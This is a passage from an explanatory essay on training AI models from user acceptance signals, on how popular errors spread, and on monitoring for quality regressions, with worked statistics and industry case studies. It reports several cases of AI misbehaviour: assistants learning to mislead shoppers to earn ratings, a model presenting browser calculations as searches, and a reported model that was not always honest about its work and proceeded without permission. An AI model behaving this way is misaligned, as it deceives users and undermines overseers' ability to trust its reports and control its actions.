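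A developer can avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this mainly with a shopping assistant. A customer wants a product that meets a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has three products to choose from. Only the assistant can see the full specifications. The customer asks it questions and decides whether to buy.

Ordinary training would collect a rating at this point. The customer then has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can earn a better rating by making that guess too hopeful. In the hindsight version, a language model simulates what happens next before the rating is given, and the rater learns whether the television meets the requirement. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so a false claim about 8K resolution no longer earns a better rating. A language model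 played both customer and rater during training.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two versions of the assistant and scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest cost $400 would score 0.8.

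| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating just after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left them much worse off, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest version. The benefit of training on hindsight also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, the model trained on hindsight averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

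This is strong evidence for showing raters the outcome, but that was easy to do in this setting because a table held the right answer. For a question about 2100, a simulator that makes the popular error would predict a good outcome. Liang and colleagues show that the assistant has no incentive to exploit such inaccuracies by misleading the user, but that doesn't help when the assistant, the user and the simulator all make the same error. Running the calendar code with the date set to 28 February 2100 would be safer than asking a model to predict the result.

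In the study, people who bought nothing also received no new information. If training works the same way, an assistant that wrongly talks customers out of a suitable product may never get a worse rating for it.

### Combining a few checks with many cheap labels

Experts can check hundreds of outputs, while a log may hold millions of unverified labels such as acceptances. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use both. The method averages the unverified labels and adds a correction, measured on cases that have both an unverified label and a trusted one.

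Let f be the cheap label, for example 1 if the user kept the output and 0 if not. Let Y be the checked label, 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not. With N outputs that have only cheap labels and n that experts have checked, the estimated share of correct outputs is

(average of f over the N outputs) + (average of Y − f over the n checked outputs).

Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is

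√[variance of (Y − f)/n + variance of f/N].

Suppose that a company has 100,000 logged outputs and users kept 82% of them. Experts check another 500, drawn at random from the same traffic, with these results:

| | Kept | Not kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 340 | 10 | 350 |
| Wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The correction, Y − f, is +1 for the 10 correct outputs that users discarded, −1 for the 60 wrong ones that they kept, and 0 for the rest. It averages −50/500, or −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 82% − 10% = 72% correct. The variance of Y − f is 0.13, and the variance of f is about 0.148. The standard error is √(0.13/500 + 0.148/100,000), or about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 75%.

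The 500 checks alone would give an estimate of 70%, with an interval of 66% to 74%. Without the log, experts would have to check about 800 outputs to match the narrower interval, so the log spares them about 300 checks, a useful but modest reduction. Almost none of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100,000 logged decisions, and the size of the reduction depends mainly on how closely users' decisions follow correctness.

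If the two were unrelated but the overall rates stayed the same, adding the cheap labels would increase the margin of error from 4.0 points to 5.3. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies each f by a weight λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap labels are biased, and λ = 0 ignores them. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes how to choose λ automatically. In the example above, the best value is about 0.75, which reduces the margin of error from 3.2 points to 3.0.

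A developer can apply the same correction when training a model to predict correctness. The corrected loss is the average loss on the log with the logged labels, plus the average difference, on the checked outputs, between the loss with the expert's label and the loss with the logged label. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid for a class of simpler problems that includes logistic regression. The proof does not cover neural reward models, and 500 checks would give a very noisy correction to a model with billions of parameters.

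Experts need to check a random sample of outputs, because a correction based only on outputs that users complained about will be wrong for the rest. Checks on last month's model may not apply to this month's, since training can change how often users approve errors. Even a random sample can miss a popular error. If one output in 10,000 contains "sacrilegious", which people often misspell, a random sample of 500 will probably contain none. Finding such errors requires extra checks on the kinds of output where people tend to be wrong.

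### Weighting users by reliability

Some users are right more often than others, and a developer can estimate which ones without knowing the correct answers. In the 1970s, Dawid and Skene published a method for this that researchers still use to combine labels from paid workers. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyses a simple form of it, in which each worker i has a fixed probability pᵢ of labelling any item correctly.

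The procedure alternates between two steps. It uses the current estimates of reliability to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate each worker's reliability as the share of their answers that appear to be right. Suppose a worker with p = 0.9 chooses A, two workers with p = 0.6 choose B, and the answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)² = 9/2.25 = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being right even though most workers chose B.

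The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each worker's error rates, works very well against random noise. If 100 of 10,000 workers always know the answer and the others guess between two options, a majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time. With enough items, Dawid–Skene can identify the 100 and make almost no errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it over majority voting when annotators have different patterns of error.

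*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method treats workers' answers as independent once the truth is fixed. A popular error breaks this main assumption. Suppose nine ordinary users and one expert judge 100 spellings. The ordinary users all make the same ten errors, and the expert makes none. The majority answer matches each ordinary user every time and the expert 90 times. The method starts from the majority answer, so it rates the ordinary users about 100% accurate and the expert 90% accurate, and it keeps all ten errors.

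The data alone don't show which side is right. Gao and Zhou note that swapping every label and replacing each worker's accuracy p with 1 − p fits the answers equally well. They therefore assume that workers are right more than half the time on average, which is sensible across all words but false for "sacrilegious".

An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is. The probability that a worker of ability α labels an item correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where a higher β means an easier item. But for any single item, reversing both the assumed correct answer and the sign of β leaves the fit unchanged. Most able users may have been right about an easy word or wrong about a misleading one, and only a prior assumption favours the first explanation.

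Checked questions solve this if they include misleading ones. In the earlier example, 10% of users knew how to spell "sacrilegious", but the correct spelling needed about 18% of responses to come from such users to prevail. A developer could reverse the result by using checked words to identify these users and giving each of their responses more than twice the usual weight.

Reliability also varies by subject, so an excellent programmer's approval of tax advice should count for no more than anyone else's. Gao and Zhou give an example with two groups of workers and two types of item. Each group is right 80% of the time on a different type and guesses on the other. When one type is much more common, the basic method gives most weight to the group that is better at it, and does worse than a majority vote on the rarer type.

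### The surprisingly popular answer

The informed minority can sometimes be found without checked answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's best-known city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect most people to get it wrong. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

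The paper illustrates this with a model in which two-thirds of people say yes. Those who say yes predict that 6/7 of all answers will be yes, and those who say no predict 5/7. The average prediction is

(2/3 × 6/7) + (1/3 × 5/7) = 17/21, or 81%.

Only 67% say "yes", fewer than predicted, while 33% say "no" against a predicted 19%, so the rule correctly selects "no". Asking people how confident they are would not have reliably identified the correct answer, because both groups in the real survey were about equally confident.

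Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people's predictions were mostly close to an even split and so gave the rule little useful information.

Later results are less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to future events in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* Among all participants in a study of American football, it picked 51.4% of winners, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among those who scored well on a football quiz, it picked 60.2%, compared with 59.0% for a majority vote. The differences are small, and nobody can know the result of a game in advance the way some people know a state capital. Still, the pattern fits the theory, since the rule depends on a better-informed minority.

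The "surprisingly popular" rule, which selects the answer that is more common than people predict, also fails when the minority it favors is wrong. Suppose that 10% of people hold a false fringe belief and expect 20% to share it, while everyone else expects 3%. The average prediction is 4.7%, below the actual 10%, so the rule selects the false belief. The proof behind the rule excludes such cases by assuming that people reason well from real evidence, but a developer can't assume that about every question.

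Acceptance logs contain no predictions about other users, so a developer would have to ask users for them. Asking about every suggestion would be impractical, but a short survey about a few hundred disputed spellings or facts could work. The winning answers could then serve as checks for training.

### Writing without suggestions

A company can also switch suggestions off for a random share of sessions and record what people write. This shows which errors the model causes, such as the 20 extra misspellings of "sacrilegious" per 100 people in the earlier example. A steady supply of such text limits how far a model can drift from human writing (see the bound in the section on feedback loops).

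Training on this text would still teach the model that the misspelling is the more common form. Fresh human data can remove errors that the model introduced, but not those that people make on their own. Such data may be more useful as a guide to natural style, with a separate check for correctness. *Right in the Right Way* uses its human demonstrations similarly.

Suggestions have to be off from the start of these sessions, because even a rejected suggestion can influence what someone types. People in them lose a feature they may be paying for, which is a reason to keep the share of such sessions small.

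### Using acceptance for timing, format and style

Users are the best judges of whether a suggestion interrupted them, whether they wanted a table or a paragraph, and whether the tone suited them. A developer can use acceptance signals to judge these matters and other evidence to judge factual correctness.

The timing of suggestions is the easiest to separate from their content. A display filter that runs before the model writes anything, as early Copilot's did, can learn when programmers want help without favouring one version of the calendar function over another.

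To train format and style, the developer can start from one checked answer, have the model rewrite it in several ways, and discard any rewrite that changes a claim. Users' choices among the rest then depend little on which facts they believe. Meta's Love score, which mostly reflects tone, is better suited to comparing these rewrites than to ranking answers with different content. Checking the rewrites matters because training a model to be warmer has raised its error rate in other experiments.

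Written feedback needs sorting before it is used in training. The method from Li and colleagues, described earlier, lets factual corrections change the model's default behaviour but keeps matters of taste out of it. A developer worried about popular errors should treat those corrections more cautiously. If a user wrongly objects that 2100 is a leap year, for example, the developer should check the answer rather than change it because of the objection.

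### Experts and questions without agreed answers

Several of these methods rely on experts, who are expensive and make mistakes. Suppose experts mislabel 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If 72% of outputs are correct, the experts will mark 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05 = 69.8% as correct on average. Checking more outputs won't remove this bias, but having several experts check each output can reduce it if their mistakes are independent.

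Experts' judgments may not be independent. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to price twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each of them. Experts can therefore share popular errors too. They are still likely to share fewer misconceptions about their field than the public does, and they can look up the answer and record their reasons, which users can't do by pressing Tab to accept a suggestion.

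Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. This is a good objection to relying on experts to judge which reply is more useful or enjoyable, but it has little force for factual questions, such as how many days February has.

Many requests, such as planning a holiday or designing a website, have no single right answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls the user "the most ideal verifier" for open-ended work by coding agents, because the user knows what the task was for. It also favors learning directly from large amounts of user feedback over training a reward model, which it expects a stronger model to exploit. The argument is persuasive for intent, since only the user can say whether a website has the right feel. But the same user may approve a payment form that stores card numbers insecurely, and collecting more feedback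 or removing the reward model would not prevent that.

Most open-ended work contains parts that someone can check, such as the opening times and train connections in a holiday plan or the code in a website. A developer can test those parts and leave the rest to the user. Where informed people disagree, as on many political questions, the only things to verify may be the facts each side relies on, and a majority's approval is no reason to train the model towards one view.

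| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, then rank by acceptance | Errors that a test, source or factuality checker covers | Untested cases, cheating, and mistakes that the test's author shares |
| Later outcomes | Bugs that reviewers or customers run into | Slow or rare faults, and faults in code that few people use |
| Hindsight ratings | False claims that the outcome contradicts | Errors that the simulator shares, and harm from not acting |
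| Prediction-powered inference | A general gap between approval and correctness | Errors confined to a few outputs, and mistakes that experts share |
| Dawid–Skene weighting without checked answers | Careless or random responses | Mistakes that most users share |
| Weighting users by checked answers | Popular errors that reliable users recognise | Errors in subjects that the checked answers don't cover |
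| Surprisingly popular rule | Popular errors that an informed minority recognises | Errors that nobody recognises, and fringe beliefs that it wrongly selects |
| Text written without suggestions | Errors that the model introduced | Errors that people make unaided |
| Acceptance for timing, format and style only | Errors that approval of content would have reinforced | Errors that the model already makes |

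## Detecting a fall in quality

Training can't prevent every error, so someone has to measure whether each new version makes more of them. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to show this, because it rises both when suggestions improve and when users check them less.

Suppose 70% of a code assistant's suggestions are correct, and users accept 60% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. Either of two different changes would raise it to 54%.

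| | Suggestions that are correct | Wrong suggestions that users accept | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 51% | 18% |
| Better suggestions | 80% | 30% | 54% | 11% |
| Less checking | 70% | 40% | 54% | 22% |

Users may accept more suggestions because the suggestions have improved or because they are checking them less. Less checking is a real possibility, since Cursor's usage figures for early 2026 suggest that developers were reviewing less of what its agents wrote. The only way to tell which is happening is to find out how many suggestions were correct.

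### A monitoring scheme

A reasonable scheme combines a fixed verified sample, expert checks of new outputs, a comparison group of users and a separate count of popular errors.

To build the fixed sample, the developer collects perhaps 1,000 requests, has experts establish what a correct answer to each must contain, and keeps them out of training. Every new version then answers the same requests, so a change in the error rate can't come from users asking harder questions. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used this design in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* to test software that predicts dangerously high blood sugar in young people with diabetes. They tested each retrained version on a fixed tenth of the patients and on the next group to arrive, which is closer to real use. They also counted how many predictions flipped between versions. A version that fixes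 30 errors and introduces 30 new ones has the same error rate as before, but users who relied on the 30 answers that used to be right will notice the difference.

A fixed sample becomes less useful with age. Requests change, and a developer who picks the highest-scoring of many candidate models on the sample will partly be selecting for luck. The grading can also change. OpenAI warns in its safety results for GPT-5.6 that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers generally shouldn't compare those scores directly with ones published elsewhere. It is safer to keep the old models and regrade their answers alongside the new models' answers.

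Experts should therefore also check a random sample of current outputs, without knowing which version wrote them. This check can reveal errors on subjects that the fixed sample doesn't cover, such as a newly released code library. If errors rise in the current outputs but not in the fixed sample, the requests may simply have become harder.

A comparison group helps to show whether quality fell because the model got worse or because requests got harder. The developer randomly assigns a small share of users to an older model, and experts check its outputs too. Both groups bring similar requests in the same weeks, so harder requests affect both. Another small group sees no suggestions, which gives the developer labels that the model hasn't influenced.

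Popular errors need a separate count because the overall error rate can fall while they increase. Suppose the fixed sample has 980 ordinary requests and 20 misleading ones, for which the common answer is wrong, such as whether 2100 is a leap year. A new version cuts the error rate on the ordinary requests from 4% to 3% but raises it on the misleading ones from 40% to 80%. The total falls from about 47 errors to about 45, so the new version looks slightly better even though its popular errors have doubled. Developers can find misleading requests in lists of common misspellings, databases of fixed bugs and surveys of misconceptions. Since the right answers are known, a program can often grade hundreds of these requests for every release with almost no effort.

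### How many outputs to check

Suppose that the old version is wrong 5% of the time and the developer wants to notice if the new one is wrong 7% of the time. A test at the 5% level will report a difference in only 5% of comparisons when the versions are equally good. A test with 80% power will detect the rise in 80% of comparisons when it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of outputs to check from each version is about

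(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With error rates of 0.05 and 0.07, this is 7.84 × 0.1126/0.0004, or about 2,200.

Smaller declines take many more checked outputs to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 checked outputs from each version, and detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes about 31,000.

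Frequent releases multiply the reviewing work. If an expert needs five minutes per output, 2,200 checks take 183 hours, or a week's work for about five people. Cursor can release up to 34 versions of Composer a week, and checking every one this way would take more than 150 full-time reviewers, even if they reused their results for the previous version. Even if quality never changed, about one comparison in 40 would appear to show a significant decline, causing nearly one false alarm a week.

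Giving both versions the same requests reduces the number needed for each comparison, because differences in difficulty between requests no longer add noise. Suppose the new version fails on 3% of requests that the old one answered correctly, and succeeds on 1% that the old one got wrong. The error rate then rises by two points, and about 780 requests are enough to detect the change. A developer could run automatic tests on every version and the expert comparison on only one version a week, but might then serve a bad version for several days.

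### Declines that pass every comparison

Suppose that each release raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. With 2,200 checked outputs from each version, a comparison with the previous version has only a 3 to 4% chance of detecting a significant decline in quality, barely higher than if nothing had changed. After 20 releases, which would take about four days at Cursor's fastest pace, the error rate has risen from 5% to 7%. A comparison between the twentieth version and the original, with the same number of checks, has an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

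Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. It arises when they only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software flags) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and lowered the other by no more than five percentage points.

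In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version kept approving them, and the final version was significantly worse than the first on both measures. Two other rules, which required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, limited the decline.

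Comparing only with the original version has a different weakness, because a version can lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the original. Feng and colleagues also simulated updates that improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. In this simulation, the rule that used only the original as its baseline did about as badly as approving everything for this reason, while the rule that used only the last approved version had the best average performance. A developer should therefore compare a new version with the current one, the original and the best version in between.

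Feng and colleagues' guarantees assume that the patient population stays much the same over time, but people's requests to an assistant keep changing. The baseline models should therefore answer both old and current requests, which requires keeping the models in working order.

### Release checks at GitHub and Cursor

GitHub tests a new completion model in three stages. First, in offline tests, the model completes code in projects with good unit tests, and GitHub measures how often the result builds and passes those tests. A separate language model also scores the completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. Next, GitHub's developers and partners compare models side by side in their daily work, and experts in particular programming languages review the results. Finally, GitHub runs an A/B test with users and releases the model only if it shows statistically significant improvements.

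Only the offline stage measures correctness directly. GitHub's example of an error it catches is a completion that wrote "dataet" instead of "dataset", which the editor also underlined in red. GitHub's listed measures for the A/B test include acceptance, retained characters and speed, so a well-disguised bug that passed the unit tests could make the live results look better. GitHub describes no comparison with versions older than the current one.

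Cursor runs tests on every new version of Composer, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. The five-hour cycle leaves little time for human checking. Jackson and colleagues say the tests check for "significant regressions", so a long series of small regressions could go undetected unless Cursor also compares each version with a much older one. Cursor has not said whether it does this.

Cursor's live monitoring caught Composer's needless questions because the share of responses with edits is easy to count. A slow rise in code that mishandles leap years would not show up in that count.

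### OpenAI's checks since April 2025

Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could block a launch over its safety evaluations, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. After the update, OpenAI committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

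A harmless habit soon got past these checks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company traced the rise to training for a playful "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples.

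No evaluation score fell sharply enough to reveal the cause. The goblins were odd enough for users and employees to notice, and OpenAI began to investigate after complaints about the model's manner. A popular error could spread in the same way without complaints, since most users don't see anything wrong with it.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader check that OpenAI has since developed. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, removes identifying details and the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then counts several kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations to test its forecasts. Because users never see the simulated answers, user approval can't influence the result.

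Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that no rates would change. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

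The method could also count popular errors if the grader could recognize them. A grader that treats 2100 as a leap year would miss that error. OpenAI adds that the simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and questions about 2100 may well be rarer than that. A developer could get around this limit by replaying only conversations about known misleading items.

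OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is good evidence that the company will act on poor results. The published reasons concern alignment tests, not a conflict with users' ratings, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that users loved but its testers distrusted. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private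 company should not be the one to decide.

### What narrow tests miss

A decline in quality can easily pass a company's own tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026 that made the results worse, though none involved training the model. One change introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff, partly because another change hid it in most sessions.

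Another change was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic released on 16 April after it passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If the drop was from 80% of tasks solved to 77%, reliably detecting it with separate sets of tasks would take about 2,900 tasks for each version. With 300 for each version, a test would detect it about one time in seven.

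Users had been complaining since early March, but Anthropic at first found it hard to tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* had described the same difficulty with complaints from August 2025. Complaints can therefore help reveal a fault, but they do so slowly and only if users notice it. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

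### Rollback and contaminated data

When a check fails after release, the quickest remedy is usually to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works only if the developer has kept a good version ready to run. If quality has fallen by equal amounts over 20 versions, going back one version recovers only a twentieth of the loss, so the developer needs the last version that did well against the fixed baseline.

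The faulty version's data also remain in the log. Suppose it showed "sacreligious" 10,000 times and users accepted it 6,800 times. If the developer restores the old model but trains its successor on the whole log, the successor will learn the same misspelling from those 6,800 acceptances. The developer should also replace any reward model trained on them, and should not use the faulty version as the reference model for a KL penalty.

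Cleaning the log is much easier if each record includes which version made the suggestion and whether the user saw it. The developer can then discard everything from the faulty version, which is safe but wasteful, or only the affected outputs. A text search will find a misspelling. For the calendar function, a program can run each accepted suggestion with a date in February 2028 and discard those that return 28 days. Filters need some care because they can miss related errors or remove good data. When OpenAI searched its training data for goblins, it also found suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

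OpenAI filtered the data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. Both steps matter, because a model trained on clean data will learn the error again if the reward still favours it. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex. Developers who train several versions at once therefore need a record of which data and rewards went into each.
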